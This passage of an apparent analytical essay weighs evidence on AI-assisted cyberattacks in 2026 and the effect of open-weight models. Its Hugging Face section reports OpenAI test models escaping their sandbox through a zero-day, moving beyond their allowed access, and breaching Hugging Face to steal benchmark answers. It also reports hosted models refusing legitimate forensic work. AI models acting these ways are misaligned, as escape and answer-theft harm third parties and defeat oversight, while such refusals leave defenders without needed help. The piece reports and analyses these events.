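Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. The project had about 50 partners by late May, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a post by Stenberg explaining that open-source projects could get access through the Linux Foundation.

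This choice of members benefits many people, because a flaw fixed in Windows or Chrome is fixed for everyone who installs the update. It leaves out hospitals, most small software companies and nearly all volunteer maintainers, though Anthropic itself scanned about a thousand open-source projects.

The large companies used their head start, and several told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a network that many websites rely on, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity, with fewer false alarms than it expects from human testers. One release by Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These reports come through Anthropic, which has an interest in them, but companies tend not to publicize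 flaws in their own products without a reason, and Mozilla's fixes are public.

The head start seems to have been much less useful to open-source projects. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, more than four months after Glasswing began. By then, maintainers had released patches for at most 629 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, since that was still the total in November. The estimate that a 120-day lead would remove 95% of the flaws a model can find assumed that a fix takes 30 days to write, release and install. Mozilla and Cloudflare may come close to that, but the projects on Anthropic's dashboard don't.

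### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face was the victim of the summer's best-known attack. In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on the ExploitGym benchmark, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left off the filters it uses for the public, to measure the most the models could do.

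The test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could install software only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that keeps copies of public packages. They found a zero-day in Artifactory, used it to escape the environment, and moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold ExploitGym's solutions. The models were trying to get the answers to the test, and there is no sign that they meant to damage anything.

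The attack on Hugging Face began on Thursday, 9 July, and lasted about four and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processes uploads. They then took control of the machine, collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud systems, and spread through several internal clusters over the weekend.

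*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Whenever they sent a destructive command to the cloud, they used a setting that simulates a change without making it. They launched the attack from another company's customer account, where someone had left a service open to the internet.

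*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which says the only customer content reached in the attack was five datasets that seem to relate to ExploitGym and CyberGym. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or with the software it distributes. A tampered model could have led to thousands of trojaned downloads.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it uses language models to sort security alerts, and several weak signals together pointed to a break-in. To find out what had happened, its staff gave the attack records to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because the records were full of real attack commands and the providers' filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. It went through more than 17,000 recorded events,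 reconstructed the sequence, listed the passwords and keys that the agents had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI still didn't know its own models were responsible when Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI identified the attack on Artifactory and began cancelling the credentials involved. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some as well and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI only then realised that the two incidents were the same.

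### What GLM-5.2 contributed

CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* says GLM-5.2 helped rein in the agent, but Hugging Face credits the model only with the investigation. Hugging Face's alert system detected the attack, and the company does not say which models that system uses. GLM-5.2's analysis still mattered for the clean-up, because staff who miss one stolen key can leave the attacker a way back in.

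Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission, and its credentials stayed on its own machines, as Ng pointed out. It didn't need the most capable model, since reading logs is easier than building exploits. GLM-5.2 did the job despite lagging by four to seven months in hacking tests.

But approved access to a closed model could have prevented the refusals. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the breach. If it had done so in June, Hugging Face could perhaps have used a hosted model for the whole investigation, although it would still have had to send the credentials outside the company. GLM-5.2 clearly saved Hugging Face the wait between a refusal and an approval. That time is valuable during an attack, but saving it doesn't show that defenders always need open weights. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, told CNA that AI companies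 should give different users different levels of access rather than simply remove their safeguards. Hugging Face also said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

Refusals by AI models can also hinder repairs. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after American models declined the work, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Sacks was arguing against limits on American models, and the SiliconANGLE report doesn't identify whose bugs they were, so his claim is weak evidence of how often this happens.

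The breach weakens one argument for closed models, that the developer can see what they are doing. OpenAI had every record of its models' work but took ten days from the start of the attack to begin investigating. It had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, so its monitoring of paying customers may be much better. Because the attacking models were closed, the breach is not evidence about criminals' use of open weights.

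Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. That is easier for a company whose business is AI models. Noze mentions a program that runs GLM-5.2 with only about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the model from disk as needed, but it is slow. A small firm with 17,000 events to examine would probably have to rent processors during a break-in or hire somebody who already has them.

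## What attacks have shown so far

Unlike OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, investigators of an ordinary break-in have only what the intruder left behind, which often doesn't show whether he used AI. The security company Sophos (2026) could examine one group's AI tools only because the group had left them on a device Sophos could access. In many incidents, Sophos warns, the monitoring data doesn't show AI help, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any company can prove.

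In autumn 2026, governments nevertheless began to blame AI for a rise in attacks. Many of the warnings did not distinguish between newly published flaws, attempts to exploit them and actual harm, although the numbers for these are very different.

### October's disclosures

Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) reports that the name "Black October" spread on Reddit, where one user called a 48-hour stretch the most serious in the history of cybersecurity. People were reacting mainly to news of flaws and breaches, and some of the events happened before October. For example, attackers tampered with the update servers of the backup program AOMEI Backupper between April and July.

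Five of the best-known incidents became public between 16 and 23 October. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) follows up on them and on an earlier flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and build code.

| Incident | Fixed or contained | Attacks known two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, two flaws in PHP | 21 October | Widespread attempts, and 24 firewalls taken over |
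| Node2Shell, a flaw in Google's Brotli compression software | 21 October | CISA lists it as exploited, but few details are public |
| Four flaws in Plex Media Server | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and other malware |
| GitLab flaw with the top severity score | 21 October | None reported |
| Earlier GitLab flaw | 12 October | Attempts, with Alpine Linux among the targets |
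| Stolen keys for eMudhra's website certificates | 17 October | No misuse confirmed |

A severity score rates how bad a successful attack would be. Attackers had no reported success with the GitLab flaw that scored 10, the maximum, but they were trying to exploit the other GitLab flaw, which already had a fix. Plex users who were hacked in October could have updated in August.

PHP2Shell best shows that many attempted attacks don't necessarily mean much damage. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the fix was announced, hundreds of thousands within two hours of the disclosure, and eventually millions, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). Yet the security company Wiz reported no successful attacks in its own data. Attackers had to adapt the exploit to each site because they can't see the server's memory,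 whose layout depends on the version of PHP, its extensions and the website's own code.

On 24 October Adel Karimi, who runs incident response at the AI company Perplexity, saw intruders run commands on three decoy servers. He had set the servers up to make this easier, for instance by limiting each to a single working process, according to the French technology site Clubic. This proved that an exploit worked, but not how often it would work on other servers.

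Two days later the security company Dream reported real victims. Starting on 23 October, attackers had taken over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and one internal management server. They combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw that had been public since May. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto's researchers confirmed the attackers' tools and results. Each takeover took under 15 minutes.

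Twenty-five servers is surely an undercount. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026) cites a scan that found roughly 884,000 internet-facing machines running PHP 8.1 or older, and many of their owners would not notice an intruder. But those machines are only potential targets, and the millions of attempts mostly reflect how easily attackers can send requests.

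AI helped defenders find these flaws. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that Calif used OpenAI's leading models, while Wiz used its own in-house ones. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the PHP team had known of the underlying bug for two years without treating it as urgent. Dream found signs that attackers used AI-assisted tools, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Published model weights therefore played no visible part in the autumn's most famous flaw.

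### How long attackers took

The time from the PHP fix to the first attack depends on what counts as an attack. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fix, though the tools seemed unable to succeed. The company ELLIO first saw scanning 5.5 hours before the fix, according to Pentest-Tools.com. The campaign against the firewalls began two days after the fix, and attackers compromised Karimi's decoys a day later.

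Attackers targeted Alpine Linux through the earlier GitLab flaw eight days after the fix. CISA listed the Plex flaws as exploited about 11 weeks after they were fixed, but attacks may have begun before the listing. These few cases are weak evidence about flaws in general, because they were famous and so people followed them closely.

They also don't show that attackers have sped up. The attacks on React2Shell in December 2025 also began within hours, months before GLM-5.3 existed. To detect a change, researchers would need to follow every flaw fixed before and after some date, including those nobody exploited, and use the same definition of a first attack throughout. They would also have to wait, because a study in early November could include only the attacks on October's flaws that came within a few weeks, which would make October look fast even if attackers had not sped up.

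Successful PHP attacks were slow to start, which fits Hacktron's own test, where the open-weight models failed to adapt the exploit to a new website. If open models learn to do this, the days between the first attempts and the first real victims may disappear.

### ARTEX

The best evidence that attackers used AI concerns a published agent toolchain called ARTEX. GitHub user Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 as a tool for testing defences. The operator chooses a target, and one model breaks the job into goals that the system can check. Planner and worker agents pursue those goals, and another reports back with steps for repeating the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026).

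Microsoft has seen Chinese and North Korean state groups and criminals use ARTEX. One of the Chinese groups, Storm-0940, made more than 151,000 failed attempts to guess passwords for Microsoft 365 accounts, peaking at 2,900 a minute. It went from choosing targets to having privileged access in less than three hours. In another case, an agent was taking data from a company's cloud store of secrets five minutes after it began searching GitHub for leaked credentials. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that ARTEX uses existing techniques and doesn't hide by default. Its bursts of requests and quick retries stand out in the logs.

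These attacks harmed people. An FBI alert of 13 November reports that attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also reports that customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service were compromised, which gave attackers access to more than 2,250 other organisations. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the alert at length.

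The number of victims in other attacks is uncertain. From 17 October, a Chinese group called Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The Vanguard USA says the group breached about 140 of them, but the security company CrowdStrike confirmed active intruders inside only nine, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. That is at most 4.5% of the targets, though some victims may not have noticed. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) describes agents that attacked web applications, cloud services and mail systems in parallel and changed approach when one failed, so a single operator can probably attack more targets this way than by hand.

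A human still gave the orders in Mandarin. Google's Rohit Nambiar called the campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who run other people's tools. He said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement.

Autumn-27's withdrawal of ARTEX on 8 October, because of its misuse, was a small test of whether a publisher can take back a toolchain. Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days later. The security company Infrawatch saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, and by late that month it had counted more than 130 variants. The FBI said that copies, adaptations and a commercial edition keep the framework available (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Withdrawing it before people had copied it might have worked better.

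### Which models attackers ran

ARTEX contains no model, so each operator has to connect one. The FBI's alert draws on an analysis of attacker-controlled ARTEX systems, in which Chinese models were the most common and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to their ability, low price and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Vapor Panda also mainly used DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

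DeepSeek publishes weights and also sells access to models on its own servers, and it isn't clear from these accounts which the attackers used. They had little reason to buy processors to run the weights themselves. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the prices AISI paid in its tests, that would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who paid DeepSeek gave up little of the privacy that Saxe worries about, because American or South Korean investigators would have trouble getting records from a Chinese company.

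If DeepSeek had kept its weights private and sold the same service just as cheaply, with equally weak refusals, the attackers who use that service could have done the same things. So these cases are weaker evidence against publishing weights than the phrase "open models" suggests. But publication does make such attacks harder to stop now, because if DeepSeek started to refuse this work, attackers could move to another company that hosts the same weights.

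Some attackers also use closed models without permission. Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents stealing keys to AI services, and the operation used the stolen keys to pay for further searches. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which let people in China reach American models and make those users harder to trace. The advisory is about companies that copy models, but criminals could use such a market too.

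### Britain's "marked rise"

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the increase extends across sectors. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks mainly to the availability of frameworks like ARTEX, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). API resellers supply access to hosted models, many of them closed, and the NCSC gave no figure for how many attackers use resellers and how many use open models.

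The NCSC statement said that agentic attack frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. Most of the attacks use default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected interfaces between programs rather than known software flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Nearly all of them would have failed against an organisation that followed standard advice. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief who co-wrote the statement, still expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on.

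The statement doesn't say how many attacks there were, but the agency's annual figures give a baseline. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the agency handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, nearly half of them nationally significant. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that 337 incidents needed its support in the year to 31 August 2026, and 80 were nationally significant. If the agency counted both years in the same way, serious incidents in Britain fell in the year that ended six days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. A marked rise from 337 a year, or six to seven a week, might only have brought the number back to its 2025 level.

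The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. PHP2Shell fits this forecast, but most of this autumn's attacks needed no exploit. The skill that distinguishes GLM-5.3 from earlier open models is little help to an attacker with a leaked password.

### Japan's 830 reports

Japanese companies reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 and 16 October, according to the Nippon.com article *Double Trouble*. They had reported fewer than 200 a month from April to June. Japanese law requires companies to tell the privacy regulator within three to five days of discovering a breach, so these figures are a better count than most. Four of the October cases affected more than 10 million people each.

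One successful attack can produce many reports, though. On 7 October the cloud company IDC Frontier said that ransomware had disabled services for 495 corporate and municipal clients, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. If every client had reported a breach, they would account for 60% of the 830 reports, but the true share may be lower because an outage doesn't always expose personal data. Even at 60%, the other 335 reports would come to 21 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring.

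Japan's MM Research Institute recorded 193 incidents in October, up 138% on September, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. The analyst David Gibson found that Japan had about half as many reported cases per person as the United States from January to September, but 43% more in October. Attackers can use the same models against both countries, so the models' release can't by itself explain why Japan's rate rose so far above the American one. Criminals may have turned their attention to Japan, or a few shared suppliers may have been badly protected.

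Nippon.com says only that people think many of the breaches involved AI. The experts who spoke to The Straits Times blamed commercial AI models and attack tools but didn't say whether the models were open. Breach reports had already passed 200 a month by July, before Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

### The FBI's December warning

On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers with AI tools had been targeting critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October, with limited human involvement. The warning followed break-ins at the Agriculture Department, an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, and the FBI's own national crime database. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* cites a New York Times report that officials increasingly suspect hackers affiliated with China who used ARTEX. US agencies have not publicly confirmed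 this, and China rejects it.

Break-ins like these also happened before attackers had strong open models. By December 2024, Salt Typhoon, one of the Chinese groups now using ARTEX, had compromised at least eight American telecommunications providers and intercepted calls. Such a group would probably have attacked some of the same agencies anyway, perhaps more slowly or with more staff.

### GLM-5.3 as a natural experiment

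The release of GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August looks like a good way to measure how much open weights help attackers, because the date is known, nobody could reverse the release, and Z.ai didn't time it in response to attacks. Several kinds of attack increased afterwards.

But too much else changed at about the same time. ARTEX appeared in July, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July, and a version of GLM-5.3-Flash with its refusals removed was online in early September. Google first saw ARTEX in its investigations in late August, so the toolchain could explain a rise in September just as well as the model could. The closed models that attackers reach through resellers were also improving, and defenders were publishing more fixes for attackers to study.

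GLM-5.3 was available in every country, so researchers also can't compare countries with and without it. They could instead compare types of attack. If the model mainly helps attackers by building exploits, attacks that need a newly built exploit should have risen faster than attacks with stolen passwords. The NCSC's account suggests the opposite, and the FBI found DeepSeek's models most often. The published accounts do not trace any of these attacks to an exploit that GLM-5.3 built. That is fairly good evidence that its release did not cause a wave of such attacks in the first three months, but it doesn't show what careful users did with it.

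### Lambert and the warnings of disaster

Lambert expected an acceleration but not crippled infrastructure. Long outages at many hospitals, banks or power companies, caused by attackers using open models, would be strong evidence against his view, as would mass exploitation of zero-days found with those models. There is no public record of either. The serious disruption in Japan was typical of an ordinary large ransomware attack. A frozen-food distributor stopped shipments to 1,200 business partners, and the websites of a prefecture and its police went down.

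Japan's reports rose so quickly that it is hard to call the rise an acceleration with confidence. The regulator could help by publishing how many separate intrusions were behind the reports. A few dozen would mean that most of the jump reflects shared suppliers, while several hundred would mean that something changed abruptly, which Lambert had not expected. In either case, his remark that little had changed a month after the weights came out now looks wrong, because the NCSC dates its rise from that same month.

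The April warnings are harder to test, because attackers never got Mythos while defenders were unprepared. The worry behind them would be better supported if investigators found an exploit for an unknown flaw, written by an open model, on many victims' machines. It would be less convincing if open models kept improving through 2027 and attackers still got in mostly with leaked passwords. That would suggest that attackers have little reason to build exploits when there are easier ways in, however good the models are at building them.

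The public record is also biased towards attackers who get caught. Investigators can recognise ARTEX because it is so noisy, and the NCSC warns that later frameworks may be quieter. A spy who runs GLM-5.3 on his own processors, finds one flaw and uses it sparingly would not appear in any of these counts.
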